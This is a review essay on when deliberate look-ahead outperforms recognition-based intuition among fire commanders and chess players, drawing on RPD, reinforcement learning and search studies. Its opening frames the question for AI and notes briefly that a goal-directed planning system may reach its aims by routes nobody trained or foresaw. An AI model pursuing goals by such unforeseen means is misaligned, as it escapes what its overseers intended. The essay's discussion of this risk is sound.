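# When explicit planning beats trained intuition in human experts, and what that predicts about AI

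## What counts as planning and what counts as trained intuition

Experts such as fire officers, doctors and chess players often act on the first option that comes to mind. At other times they work out what an action would lead to before they commit to it. Psychologists have studied both since the 1940s, when Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud over an unfamiliar position, and they still disagree about when working things out gives better results. The related question for AI is whether a highly capable system can act well on trained responses alone or will need goal-directed planning, in which it selects actions because it predicts they will bring about an outcome it represents as its aim. The answer matters for safety because a system that plans towards an aim may find ways to reach it that nobody trained or foresaw.

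### One fire, decided twice

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 experienced fire officers about difficult incidents. One officer had commanded at a simple house fire and had sent a crew inside with a hose to hit the base of the fire, considering no other option at the scene. In the interview, the researchers raised the alternative of taking the hose round the back, breaking some windows and attacking from there, which might even have been faster.

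In the interview, the commander described the consequences. Water from the back drives a fire further into the house, while a crew inside can push it out. Attacking from the back could still be right if the house were empty or not worth saving, or if fighting from inside put neighbouring buildings at risk. The commander had made the choice at the fire by recognition, and later defended it by reasoning about its consequences. That later reasoning isn't evidence that the commander had the same thoughts at the scene.

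From here on, trained intuition means a fast judgement produced by recognising patterns learned from experience, without working through consequences. Explicit planning means choosing an action by representing possible future states and judging them against an aim. The first definition follows the psychologist Herbert Simon, who wrote that "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition", a formula that Kahneman and Klein (2009) both endorse in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*.

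Intuition counts as trained only if it comes from practice, often thousands of hours of it. Kahneman and Klein discuss a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Although their answer is fast and effortless and feels the same as a skilled one, it doesn't come from experience with the problem. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe how a learner driver has to remember to check the blind spot, while an experienced driver checks it without thinking. The deliberate step has become automatic, and experts often struggle to explain how they perform such steps.

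Two research traditions have shaped the evidence. Naturalistic decision making, which took form at a meeting of some 30 researchers in 1989, studies experienced people at work to learn what they notice that novices miss. The heuristics-and-biases tradition, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky founded, tests judgement against statistical or logical standards, mostly in the laboratory, and looks for systematic error. *A naturalistic decision making perspective on studying intuitive decision making* (Klein, 2015) explains that the two traditions use the word "intuition" differently. Naturalistic researchers treat it as the product of experience, while heuristics-and-biases researchers treat it as a source of error. A third school, which studies "fast and frugal" heuristics, uses the word for general-purpose shortcuts that novices can use too. The disagreement is therefore partly about words,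 and Kahneman and Klein eventually agreed that much depends on validity, meaning how reliably the cues in an environment predict outcomes.

### Four meanings of deliberation

"Deliberation", the usual opposite of intuition, is a more ambiguous term. *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs* gives a typical description, in which deliberative processes are slower, controlled and effortful, and support hypothetical thinking and mental simulation. This combines a duration, a feeling of effort and a kind of computation. At least four activities need to be distinguished: comparing several options, looking ahead along a line of action, taking more time, and applying a formal rule.

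In a second incident from the fire study, the commander looked ahead by examining four options in turn, without comparing them with each other. A semi-conscious woman who had jumped from a highway overpass was hanging face down across the supports of a sign, and he had to get her into a harness. He first thought of the standard rescue harness. He imagined turning her over to fasten it from the front and saw that this would endanger her and his crew, while fastening it from behind would strain her back. A rescue strap had the same faults, and he couldn't think of another way to use it that was simple enough to explain to his crew. He then thought of the belt that firefighters clip to their ladders, which fastens from behind with one buckle, and ordered it.

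Looking ahead, or forward search, means working through sequences of actions and responses from the present situation. The commander used its simplest form, mental simulation, which means imagining how one course of action would unfold, usually to test it rather than compare it with others. Simulation can test only the options a person thinks of, and only for the faults they think to imagine. The commander didn't foresee that a ladder belt, sized for firefighters in heavy coats, would be too loose on a slender woman. She slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. Tying a rope to her wrists would have been simpler, but he didn't think of it until afterwards.

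People can also compare options without looking far ahead. Klein and colleagues found ten decision points at which a commander consciously weighed options against each other, excluding a week-long fire at an oil pumping station where groups made many of the decisions over hours. The commanders compared options on one or a few criteria, such as time and risk, and a person can rank two options that way without thinking far ahead about either.

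The time a decision takes doesn't distinguish these activities either. By the officers' own rough estimates, the overpass decision took less than a minute, as did five of the ten comparisons, while nine of the 117 decisions that the researchers attributed to recognition took longer. Laboratory researchers have nonetheless often treated quick answers as intuitive. In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) showed that this inference can fail because people choose quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when the options are close. When they controlled for strength of preference in two sets of choice data, neither type of choice was systematically faster, and they could make a speed difference appear or vanish by changing the options on offer. Myrseth and Wollbrant (2016), in *Fairness is intuitive*,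 a commentary on a paper of that name, likewise argued that even if intuitive decisions are fast, a fast decision need not be intuitive.

Asking people to deliberate is not a reliable way to separate planning from intuition either. In one experiment in *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses*, participants who planned to deliberate took 9.5 seconds on average, against 5.6 for those who planned to answer spontaneously. In another, those who planned to deliberate took exactly as long as a control group. The control group may have been deliberating anyway, or the instruction may have had no effect, and response times alone cannot distinguish the two.

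Unlike the others, applying a formal rule need not involve any foresight. Kahneman and Klein recount a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, in which 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a formula that weighted the 11 test scales as that clinician seemed to weight them. On new cases, the formulas almost always beat the clinicians they were based on, because they applied the same weights every time. They contained no extra knowledge and no model of what would happen to the patients. Applying a rule can also require intuition. Only someone who can recognise the danger can use the sound rule "If the firefighters are in danger, remove them."

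So evidence for one of these activities is not evidence for the others. If a formula predicts outcomes better than clinicians do, that supports the value of consistency, but it leaves open whether the clinicians would gain from imagining consequences. If doctors do better with ten more minutes, they may have compared diagnoses or just noticed a symptom they had missed. Explicit planning, as defined above, requires representing future states. Comparison, extra time and rules may accompany it, but none of them is enough to count as planning.

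### Stored values and computed values

Neuroscientists and computer scientists distinguish planning from trained intuition more exactly, using reinforcement learning theory, which describes how a person, animal or machine can learn from reward which actions to take. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) introduces the distinction with the example of choosing a route home from work.

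Suppose the drive has two steps. From the office, a driver takes either the bridge road or the tunnel road, each 10 minutes long, and then a street home, which takes 10 minutes from the bridge and 15 from the tunnel. After months of driving home, the driver estimates that the trip takes 20 minutes if the first turn is toward the bridge and 25 if it is toward the tunnel. Stored estimates like these, learned from past outcomes, of how good an action is are called cached values. They are also called "model-free" because the driver can use them without a model of each action's consequences.

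One evening roadworks lengthen the street beyond the bridge from 10 minutes to 25. A driver who has heard the news and keeps a map in mind changes one number, adds 10 and 25, gets 35, and takes the tunnel that same evening. This is model-based choice, computed from knowledge of what actions lead to and how good those results are. A driver who relies on cached values takes the bridge, because the stored figure is still 20. On getting home after 35 minutes, this driver corrects the estimate by some fraction of the error. If the fraction is one fifth, then

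new estimate = 20 + 0.2 × (35 − 20) = 23 minutes,

which still looks better than 25. A second bad evening raises the estimate to 25.4, and only on the third does the driver try the tunnel.

Using a cached value takes a single act of recall. Model-based choice adapts at once but takes time and working memory, and Dolan and Dayan (2013) note in *Goals and Habits in the Brain* that these demands soon become unrealistic as the tree of possible futures deepens. They also give two tests of whether behaviour is goal-directed: it should reflect knowledge of what the action brings about, and the person should want that outcome at the moment of choice. Someone who keeps working for a food after eating so much of it that they want no more fails the second test.

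The two-step task is a standard experiment for separating the two kinds of choice in people. In one version, the player picks one of two spaceships. Each flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet otherwise, and there the player picks an alien who may hand over treasure. If a ship makes one of its rare trips and the player wins, a player relying on cached values tends to pick the same ship again, because choosing it led to treasure. A player using a model of the flights switches, because the other ship is more likely to reach the planet where the treasure was. People's choices show a mix of both patterns.

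How far this applies to experts is less clear. A participant in such a task learns values for a handful of options over a few hundred trials. A fire commander recognises that a building he has never seen before is of a familiar type, and so has expectations about how the fire will move. Trained intuition is like a cached value because it gives an answer without a search, but it generalises much further and may include some knowledge of causes.

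### Where look-ahead stops

Planning all the way to the outcome is rarely possible. Gobet and Charness (2006) calculate in *Expertise in Chess* that if a master considers only four plausible moves at each turn, an average game of 76 turns (38 for each side) contains 4^76 lines of play, a number with 46 digits. The player must therefore stop looking ahead at some point and judge the position reached. This quick estimate of how good a situation is, called evaluation, is largely trained intuition in people.

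Most real planning therefore mixes the two. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, give the mixture a formula. A person who plans three steps ahead values an action at

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³Q.

Here r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards the person foresees at each step, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards, and Q is the cached value of carrying on from the state reached after the third step. The planning depth is the number of steps the person works out before using the cached value. At depth zero, only the cached value remains, which represents habit. As the depth grows, the cached value counts for less.

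To see whether people choose this way, the researchers gave two groups of 15 people a three-stage version of the two-step task. One group had 2 seconds for each response and the other had 0.7 seconds. At the first stage, both groups mixed full planning with planning one step ahead and then relying on a cached value, and the hurried group relied more on the shallower method. Neither group's first choices showed pure habit. People therefore also decide how far ahead to plan. Theorists describe this decision using the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in a choice from further thought, minus a penalty for the time and effort that thought takes.

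More search can also compensate for weaker evaluation, and vice versa. Deep Blue, the program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched hundreds of millions of positions a second and evaluated each one crudely. Moderately skilled human players generate about four moves a minute, so their evaluation of each position has to be far better.

The meaning of "depth" varies between studies. In chess it is usually the number of moves a player looks ahead, while in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* it is the number of gems on a grid that a player takes into account before setting off. According to *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, a brain network that has learned an environment well could settle on a whole sequence of actions at once, weighing many futures in parallel. If so, some planning would be quick and leave few traces of search.

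### How researchers tell them apart

Nobody can observe planning directly, so every method infers it from indirect evidence. Interviews can cover real emergencies, which laboratory experiments cannot. Klein and colleagues let each officer describe the whole incident, then built a timeline and asked what else could have been done at each point. To avoid hearing only what they hoped to hear, they asked for rules and comparisons first. But the accounts depended on memory, the interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives themselves, and nobody formally checked whether two coders would classify a decision the same way. If an officer compared options without being aware of it, the decision would be classified as recognition. Klein believes experts do not compare options unconsciously either, but interviews cannot show whether he is right.

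De Groot's method, thinking aloud, avoids most of the reliance on memory and records moves in the order a player considers them. But it misses whatever happens before the player has anything to say. Eye-tracking experiments that Gobet and Charness review suggest that a lot happens in that time, since strong players are already looking at the relevant squares within about a second of seeing a new position. Samples also tend to be small, and de Groot's main comparison included just five grandmasters and five weaker experts.

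People can still plan under time limits meant to leave room only for intuition. In a study by Keramati and colleagues, participants continued to plan when they had 0.7 seconds for each response. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, at least half the participants still adjusted a habit's influence to suit the task when they had 0.6 seconds. Occupying working memory may isolate habit better. When participants in one two-step experiment had to hold two numbers in mind, signs of model-based choice almost disappeared.

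Chess engines, programs stronger than any human player, can grade each move by how much worse it is than the best one available. Researchers can use these grades to compare a player's first idea with the move chosen after thought, as *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) does with rated moves. A grade doesn't show how the player found the move. It also assumes perfect play afterwards, so a practical choice that sets a human opponent hard problems can score badly.

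For whole games the usual measure is the Elo rating, a scale of playing strength on which a given point difference implies an expected score between two players. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. In the common form of the scale, player A's expected score against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400)).

An International Master is typically rated about 2400 and a master about 2200. For these ratings, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5, and E is 1/(1 + 0.316), or about 0.76. Over 100 games, the stronger player should score about 76 points, draws included. A 200-point gap implies the same score anywhere on the scale, so researchers can express the effect of extra thinking time, or of extra search in a program, in Elo points. Like an engine's grade, the rating measures how well someone plays but not how much of that strength comes from recognition and how much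 from look-ahead.

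## How experts recognise a workable action

The recognition-primed decision (RPD) model, which Klein and colleagues drew from their interviews with fire officers, accounts for how a commander who considers only one option can be confident in it and judge it without comparing it to others. *Making Decisions in Natural Environments* (Klein, 1997) explains that experience makes the first action the commander thinks of a reasonable one, and that the commander can judge it by imagining it being carried out.

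### From cues to action

One of the commanders answered a call about a suspected fire in the basement of an apartment building. On the way he expected burning rubbish, and as he walked past the front he saw no smoke at the windows or the outside stairs. In the basement he found the laundry chute on fire and the flames spreading up past the ceiling. He recognised it as the kind of fire that a building channels upwards and that firefighters should hit from above. He thought he could contain it, so he sent a hose to the second floor and never considered evacuating the building.

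He then found that the fire had passed the third floor, and saw smoke coming from the eaves at the front. He pictured how the fire must have climbed the chute to the fourth floor, hit the ceiling and spread along the hall. His main aim changed from putting it out to search and rescue, and he immediately called a second alarm to bring more crews. They would search the fourth floor and keep the front stairway clear, which had hardly mattered until then.

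In the RPD model, recognising a situation as typical tells an expert which cues matter, what to expect next, which aims are realistic and what action usually works. In the basement fire, the important cue was the path of the flames. The commander expected to be able to contain the fire, aimed to put it out and knew to attack from above. His expectation also let him discover that he was wrong. At a plastics factory, another commander aimed his hoses at the source of the smoke. If he was hitting the base of the fire, the smoke should have turned whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. When it didn't, he concluded that the fire was further inside.

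The model has three variants, which differ in what the expert does between recognising a situation and acting. In a simple match, which Klein thinks is probably the most common, the expert acts at once.

If the situation is unclear, or an expectation fails, the expert has to work out what is happening. One way is to look for a story that would explain all the signs and, if there are several, to judge which is the most plausible. Sometimes the expert acts before finding a story. One officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the base of the fire, at the back. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was becoming intensely hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire was in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues inferred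 that he had noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water didn't fit together as they normally would.

In the remaining variant, the expert understands the situation but tests an action by mental simulation before ordering it. At a car crash, firefighters were shouting for the commander to fetch a hydraulic tool for prying metal apart, the standard way to reach a trapped driver. He had noticed that the roof supports were severed, and realised that his crew could push the roof off and lift the driver out. He spent a few seconds imagining the angle of the lift, how to turn the driver and where to support his back. The imagined rescue worked, so he ran through it at least once more and then ordered it, and it succeeded.

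When a simulation reveals a flaw in the plan, the expert tries to repair it. If the repair fails, the expert rejects the plan and considers the next most typical action, as the commander at the overpass did when he moved from the harness to the strap and then to the ladder belt. The harness and the strap were both standard equipment, which suggested to the researchers that experts remember an ordered list of responses for each type of situation.

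The process ends with the first action that seems workable, even if a better one exists. Simon had described this kind of choice in the 1950s and called it satisficing, but he hadn't explained how people could find a workable option without generating many. In the RPD model they find it through experience, so the process should fail when they lack experience. Klein (1995), in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, describes a review of 25 poor decisions that fits this prediction. Lack of experience was by far the most common cause, and a smaller number of the decisions went wrong because timely information was missing. In other cases the decision makers had all the information they needed, but explained away each warning sign and kept a mistaken view of the situation.

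### How often commanders decide this way

The commanders rarely talked about decisions they had found difficult, though Klein and colleagues had expected them to. They averaged 23 years of experience, and all had at least 12. The researchers identified 156 decision points in 32 incidents and attributed 127 (81%) to recognition. The commanders compared options at 18 (just under 12%) and had to construct a new option at the other 11.

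The local crews had never faced anything like the oil pumping station fire, and recognition accounted for only 10 of the 22 decisions there, compared with 117 of 134 elsewhere. But the extra time and the group decisions at that fire may explain part of the difference.

The percentages also depend on what the researchers counted as a decision. They included any point at which another action was possible, even a poor one that only a novice would consider. That makes sense for finding out what experience contributes, since a less experienced officer might have chosen differently. But it also includes many moments when the commander saw no choice to make, which raises the share of decisions that count as recognition. Memory may also raise this share, because an officer who briefly weighed two options might remember only the one he chose, even if the incident was recent. More than a third of the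 incidents had happened within the previous three months.

In 2015, Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey reported a study that relied less on memory. Commanders in the UK wore helmet cameras at 33 real incidents, from ones with little threat to life to major road accidents. Coders classified what each commander was doing as assessing the situation, forming a plan or carrying one out, and the researchers analysed which activity followed which. They also used the footage to prompt the commanders' recollections.

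Official guidance told commanders to gather information, consider alternatives and form a plan before acting. In the footage, commanders went straight from assessment to action significantly more often than from assessment to planning. They did this even at the start of an incident, when planning should have been easiest to see.

Cohen-Hatton and Honey suggest in *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes* that the commanders may have acted by recognition, as the RPD model predicts, or may have planned without showing it. The video study supports the earlier interviews on the order of visible events, and makes it less likely that the planning stage was missing from those interviews only because people had forgotten it. But helmet-camera footage can't show how much the commanders were silently thinking ahead.

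Neither study shows that recognition was the best method. Klein and colleagues didn't set out to judge whether the decisions were correct, and they came across some errors. Klein argues that recognition works better in such settings because formal comparison, in which a person scores every option on every criterion, fails when time is short, goals are vague or data are inconsistent. This is a good argument against scoring every option during a fire, but a commander might still gain from considering one more, such as the rope that would have made the overpass rescue simpler.

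Naturalistic researchers often have no independent measure of a good decision, because the tasks they study have no known right answer. They tend to treat what experts do as the standard, which makes it hard to discover that experts would do better with another method. Cohen-Hatton and Honey describe how recognition could lead a commander to respond to the most urgent cue and overlook the rest of the incident. On hearing that people are trapped in a house, the commander might send in a crew to rescue them at once, although the smoke suggests an imminent backdraft, an explosive burst of flame that occurs when air reaches a fire starved of oxygen.

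Klein suggests that comparing options makes more sense than relying on recognition when people are inexperienced, have ample time, must justify their choice to others or need the best option rather than just a workable one. Similarly, the UK's National Fire Chiefs Council says in its guidance that the first commander to reach an incident where lives are at risk is more likely to decide intuitively, while a senior commander planning the response to a large incident is more likely to use analysis.

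### What experts recognise

The fire commanders rarely recalled a particular earlier fire. Klein and colleagues asked about such memories and found only three that had affected a decision. In one, a commander saw a billboard near the roof of a burning apartment building, remembered another billboard that had collapsed, and moved the crowd back. More often, hundreds of similar fires seemed to have merged into a general idea of what a house fire is like and how to fight it.

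In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon proposed a more detailed theory of what these general patterns contain in chess, in which players see a position as a set of chunks. Chunks are small, familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns. Recognising a chunk brings to mind what the player has learned to associate with it, including moves, plans and tactical ideas. On this theory, stronger players have more and larger chunks in memory, so more good moves come to mind without a search.

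Small chunks don't easily explain how a master can quickly form an impression of a whole position. Fernand Gobet and Simon addressed this in 1996 with the theory of templates. A template develops from a chunk that a player meets often. It has a stable core and variable parts, which the player can fill with details of the current position in about a quarter of a second. For example, a template for positions from a certain opening might have the usual pawns as its core and a particular knight's location as a variable part. Templates allow a player to take in a large part of the board quickly, but the player still has to build the whole from parts.

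In their 1986 book *Mind over Machine*, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus argued instead that experts grasp a situation as a whole, without ever identifying its components, and rarely deliberate over ordinary tasks. On their account, the number of pieces shouldn't affect a player's quick judgement of a position, because the player sees the whole position immediately, whereas more pieces should make that judgement worse if the player has to find and combine chunks.

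Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023), in *Intuition in chess*, tested these predictions with 63 players of candidate master level or higher. Eight were rated above 2700, a level only 39 players worldwide had reached at the time. Each player saw 56 positions from recent professional games for five seconds each, and judged who was better on a seven-step scale from a decisive advantage for Black to a decisive advantage for White. It mattered that players judged the whole position, because a player can sometimes find the best move by looking at only part of the board. The researchers measured each error as the number of steps between the player's answer and a chess engine's evaluation.

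Stronger players made smaller errors, and they took no longer to answer. Differences in Elo rating accounted for 44% of the variance in error between players. The line that best fitted the data was

average error = 3.148 − 0.000721 × Elo rating.

For a player rated 2100, this gives an average error of about 1.63 steps, and for a player rated 2700, about 1.20. Both errors are large. Calling every position equal would have given an average error of 1.71, because the researchers had chosen equal numbers of positions for each step of the scale. The candidate masters averaged 1.58, only slightly better, and the world-class group averaged 1.17. So a five-second impression is informative, much more so for the strongest players, but it is a rough guide even for them.

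Complexity also made the judgements worse. The average error was 1.31 for simple positions, which had about 16 pieces, and 1.50 for complex ones, which had about 25. Philippe Chassy and colleagues conclude that players build up their view of a position very quickly but step by step, as template theory predicts. Chassy and Gobet, who developed the template-based theory of intuition, co-wrote the study.

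The result counts against the claim that experts see everything at once, but it isn't conclusive evidence for chunks and templates. Positions with more pieces can vary in more ways, so a player is less likely to have seen a similar one before. Someone who judged the whole board at once by its similarity to past positions might also do worse when there were more pieces. Players also have time in five seconds for a little calculation, though not to deliberately check everything that chess manuals recommend. Chassy and colleagues note that just counting the pieces in a typical position would take longer.

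### Whether the first idea is the best one

According to the RPD model, an expert's first idea is usually workable. In a 1995 experiment that Klein describes, he and three colleagues tested this claim by giving four difficult positions to 16 skilled chess players. The players thought aloud as they looked for a good move, and the researchers recorded the first move each player mentioned, whether or not the player chose it. Panels of grandmasters had already analysed the games the positions came from and awarded points to every move they considered playable.

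The grandmasters had given points to 41 of the 64 first moves (64%), but to only 20 of the 124 legal moves in the four positions (16%). First ideas were therefore much better than random choices. Beating random choice is easy, though, because most legal moves in a chess position are too poor for a skilled player to consider. The experiment supports the claim that experts usually think of something workable first, but a player who always acted on the first idea would often have gone wrong, since more than a third of the first moves (23 of 64) had earned no points.

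A harder test is to compare an expert's first idea with the same expert's later ones. Johnson and Raab proposed in 2003 that experienced people use a "take-the-first" heuristic. They think of options in order of quality, stop after a few and usually choose the first. Unlike the RPD model, the heuristic doesn't require them to simulate the option before they act. In Johnson and Raab's research with athletes, experts stopped after three or four options and chose the first more than 60% of the time, according to *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*

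The experiment in that 2022 paper tested the heuristic on 34 chess players in three groups, whose average ratings were 1659, 2227 and 2506. Each player had 15 seconds to write down a move for a position, then 45 seconds to list other candidates and four more minutes to calculate and choose a final move. A pilot study had suggested that players needed the full 15 seconds to take in a position, but could start calculating specific lines if they had longer. Two grandmasters, with help from an engine, rated the moves from 1 for a losing blunder to 5 for the best move.

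In the top group, the masters, the first candidate move was significantly better than the second and third. The two weaker groups showed no such order, but many of their players hadn't listed a second or third move, which made any order harder to detect. The extra minutes improved the weaker players' choices but not the masters'. This difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant, and with only ten masters and four positions, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from further thought. The masters' moves averaged 3.75 out of 5, so they still had room to improve.

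The researchers had also predicted that masters would generate fewer options than weaker players, because they would recognise a good move and stop. The masters listed 3.6 options on average and the weakest group 2.8, but this difference wasn't significant either.

*Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (Raab, Klenk and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure online with 92 players, mostly below master level, using the same four positions. First moves were rated slightly higher than later ones, but the difference wasn't significant. Players listed 2.2 moves on average and kept their first as their final choice in only 37% of cases. They kept it more often in strategic positions (47%), which called for a long-term plan, than in tactical ones (28%), where a few exact moves could decide the game. Higher-rated players again tended to list more moves,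 especially in the tactical positions.

Raab and colleagues conclude that take-the-first becomes reliable only at higher levels of expertise. This conclusion fits both sets of results, but the evidence for a threshold is limited. The later experiment included no comparable group of masters, took place online without supervision and used only four positions. Some players also said they didn't have enough time to calculate their moves and type them in.

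The paper's other conclusion, that intuitive choices were no worse than deliberate ones, is hard to reconcile with its averages. On the grandmasters' five-point scale, the moves players chose under time pressure averaged 2.32, compared with 2.93 for those chosen without it.

The tests of take-the-first measure how good an idea is when it first comes to mind. In the RPD model, an expert can also examine the idea before acting on it, so the model doesn't fit neatly under intuition. A simple match involves no explicit planning. But the commander at the car crash planned explicitly along a single branch, representing a series of future states, from pushing off the roof to supporting the driver's back, and judging them against the aim of getting the driver out safely.

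Klein and colleagues compared this process to de Groot's finding that chess grandmasters would pick a favourite move and explore it more and more deeply. Chassy and colleagues likewise argue that recognition and search nearly always alternate. If so, experts are already planning whenever they test an idea by imagining its consequences, and the practical questions are how many more steps to look ahead, how many possible responses to consider, and whether to examine a second option before acting on the first.

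## How experts look ahead and what the extra time is worth

Board games are useful for studying look-ahead because the rules determine what each side can do next. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) built a computer model of the steps in look-ahead and used it to predict people's moves in an enlarged version of noughts and crosses. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 36-square board, and the first to get four in a row wins.

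### How a search works

The model first generates a few candidate moves. It simulates each one and scores the resulting position by counting patterns of pieces. Some patterns count for more than others, much as a queen is worth more than a pawn in chess. The model then takes the highest-scoring candidate and simulates the opponent's replies to it.

Van Opheusden and colleagues illustrate these steps with a small tree, in which each number estimates how good a position is for Black:

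```
Black to move
|-- Move A: looks worth 2.3
|     |-- White's reply 1: 5.2
|     |-- White's reply 2: 4.8
|     `-- White's reply 3: 0.3
`-- Move B: looks worth 1.8
```

Move A looks better at first, but one of White's replies leaves Black with a position worth only 0.3. White will choose that reply, so A is worth 0.3. Computer scientists call this correction "backing up" the value. Move B, at 1.8, now looks better.

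Black should judge A by White's best reply, not by the average of the replies. The average is 3.4, which makes A look even better than it did at the start, but Black can rely on that figure only if White can be counted on to miss the best reply. If reply 3 completed four in a row for White, A would lose the game, however good the other two replies were for Black.

The model hasn't yet examined White's replies to B, so it does that next. It keeps extending whichever line currently looks best, so it looks further ahead along some lines than others. It also prunes, dropping moves with low values without examining the replies. Pruning saves a lot of computation, but it can make the model miss a winning line that starts with an unattractive move. The model also overlooks some patterns at random, to imitate human lapses of attention.

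In the example, looking ahead helps only if Black thinks of reply 3. Chess masters seem to be good at finding such replies. In *Chess Masters' Hypothesis Testing*, Cowley and Byrne found that masters more readily thought of sequences that refuted their own plans than novices did, while novices tended to think of sequences that confirmed theirs.

Chess offers far more moves than the example. Chassy and colleagues showed players simple positions, which averaged about 29 legal moves, and complex ones, which averaged about 40. With 35 moves at every turn, looking three moves ahead for each side means 35^6, or about 1.8 billion, continuations. The masters in a think-aloud experiment reported in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (Gobet, 1998) mentioned about five positions a minute. At that rate, they would need about 700 years to reach the end of every line.

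Considering only four moves at each turn reduces the number of continuations to 4,096, but examining them all would still take about 14 hours. The masters took 11 minutes on average and mentioned 58 positions. Players must therefore rely mostly on recognition to pick the few moves worth examining and to judge the positions where they stop looking ahead.

### Whether stronger players search more

In the 1940s, de Groot found that his grandmasters searched little more than his weaker experts. The grandmasters considered 35 positions on average and the experts 31. Their longest lines averaged 6.8 and 6.6 moves, counting each side's move separately. But on a scale from 0 for a losing move to 5 for a winning one, the grandmasters' choices averaged 4.8 and the experts' 2.6. De Groot concluded that the grandmasters' main advantage was what they saw in a position. In his view, the world champion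 Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after 15 minutes.

The psychologist Dennis Holding objected in 1985 that de Groot had tested too few players to detect a difference in search. The objection is reasonable, since each group had only five players and the number of positions they considered varied widely. Holding argued that researchers had overrated pattern recognition, and that chess skill depends on search, evaluation and knowledge. He drew on newer experiments with weaker players, including one by Neil Charness in which average search depth rose by about half a step for every 200 Elo points.

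Gobet gave de Groot's main position to 48 Swiss players, 12 at each of four skill levels, who had up to 30 minutes to find a move. The table compares their averages with those of de Groot's players.

| Group | Move quality (0–5) | First moves considered | Positions considered | Average depth in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Groot's grandmasters | 4.8 | 4.2 | 35 | 5.4 |
| De Groot's experts | 2.6 | 3.4 | 31 | 4.8 |
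| Swiss masters (2200–2450) | 4.6 | 3.2 | 58 | 5.0 |
| Swiss experts (2000–2200) | 3.3 | 4.8 | 58 | 4.6 |
| Swiss class A (1800–2000) | 2.3 | 6.5 | 57 | 3.7 |
| Swiss class B (1600–1800) | 2.5 | 4.8 | 34 | 2.9 |

Holding was right that stronger players search deeper. Among the Swiss players, depth rose by about 0.6 steps for every 200 Elo points, close to the figure Charness had found. But neither the number of positions they considered nor the length of their longest lines differed reliably between skill levels. Masters considered about half as many first moves as class A players, and tended to go straight back to the same move to examine it further.

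The longest line, 23 steps, came from a class A player. Gobet suggests that this player couldn't judge the positions along the way well enough to stop, so he kept going until he reached an endgame simple enough to understand.

Another player, rated 2001, shows how a search can fail at the start. Over 13 minutes he followed 12 lines and mentioned 52 positions. He considered taking a knight on a central square with his own knight, and returned to the idea later. The winning move was to take that knight with a bishop, but he never tried it as a first move, so looking deeper along his chosen lines wouldn't have helped him. He chose a pawn move that scored 1 out of 5.

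Gobet also estimated how much of the stronger players' advantage came from search. Elo rating accounted for 29% of the variation in move quality, and still accounted for 18% after he controlled for the number of positions players searched and their average and maximum search depth. So more than half of what rating predicted was unrelated to these measures of search. This is only indirect evidence for recognition, which the experiment didn't measure, and it comes from a single chess position.

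Among top players, the stronger ones may even search less. In an experiment by Pertti Saariluoma with tactical positions and a ten-minute limit, masters rated about 2200 considered 52 positions on average, while stronger players, at international master and grandmaster level, considered 23 and looked less far ahead. Gobet's explanation is that knowledge of patterns brings moves to mind quickly, which makes deep search easier, but also helps players evaluate positions better, which makes deep search less necessary.

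Strong players can still search a great deal when a position requires it. Campitelli and Gobet (2004) concluded in *Adaptive expert decision making* that earlier research had "vastly underestimated" how much experts could search, and that players switch between extensive search and rapid evaluation depending on the task. For *Expertise in complex decision making*, Connors, Burns and Campitelli (2011) repeated de Groot's procedure on two positions with 22 players, including six grandmasters. The grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the weaker players, but the results supported de Groot's overall conclusions.

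### What players improve as they learn

Chess is too complex for researchers to infer a player's planning depth precisely from moves alone. Four-in-a-row is simpler, though it still has about 12 million billion possible unfinished positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted their model to each person's choices by adjusting how far it searched, how it weighted patterns and how often it overlooked them. In one experiment with 40 players, the fitted models correctly predicted about 41% of the moves not used in the fitting. The squares the model visited in its search also resembled those that players looked at, which suggests that it captures something of how people plan as well as which moves they choose.

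The researchers then had 30 people play against computer opponents over five sessions. The players improved by an average of 90 Elo points (standard error 26) between the first and last sessions. In the model, deeper planning accounted for 36 points of this and better attention, meaning fewer overlooked patterns, for 46. Changes in evaluation lowered their rating by about 7 points. These effects add up to about 75 points, so the model doesn't account for all of the improvement.

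Planning depth rose by about a quarter of a step per session, even though the players moved faster. In a separate test, more experienced players were better at reconstructing the patterns the model uses to evaluate positions. The researchers suggest that seeing these patterns more clearly let the players evaluate more positions in the same time and so plan further ahead. If so, part of the gain from deeper planning depended on better recognition.

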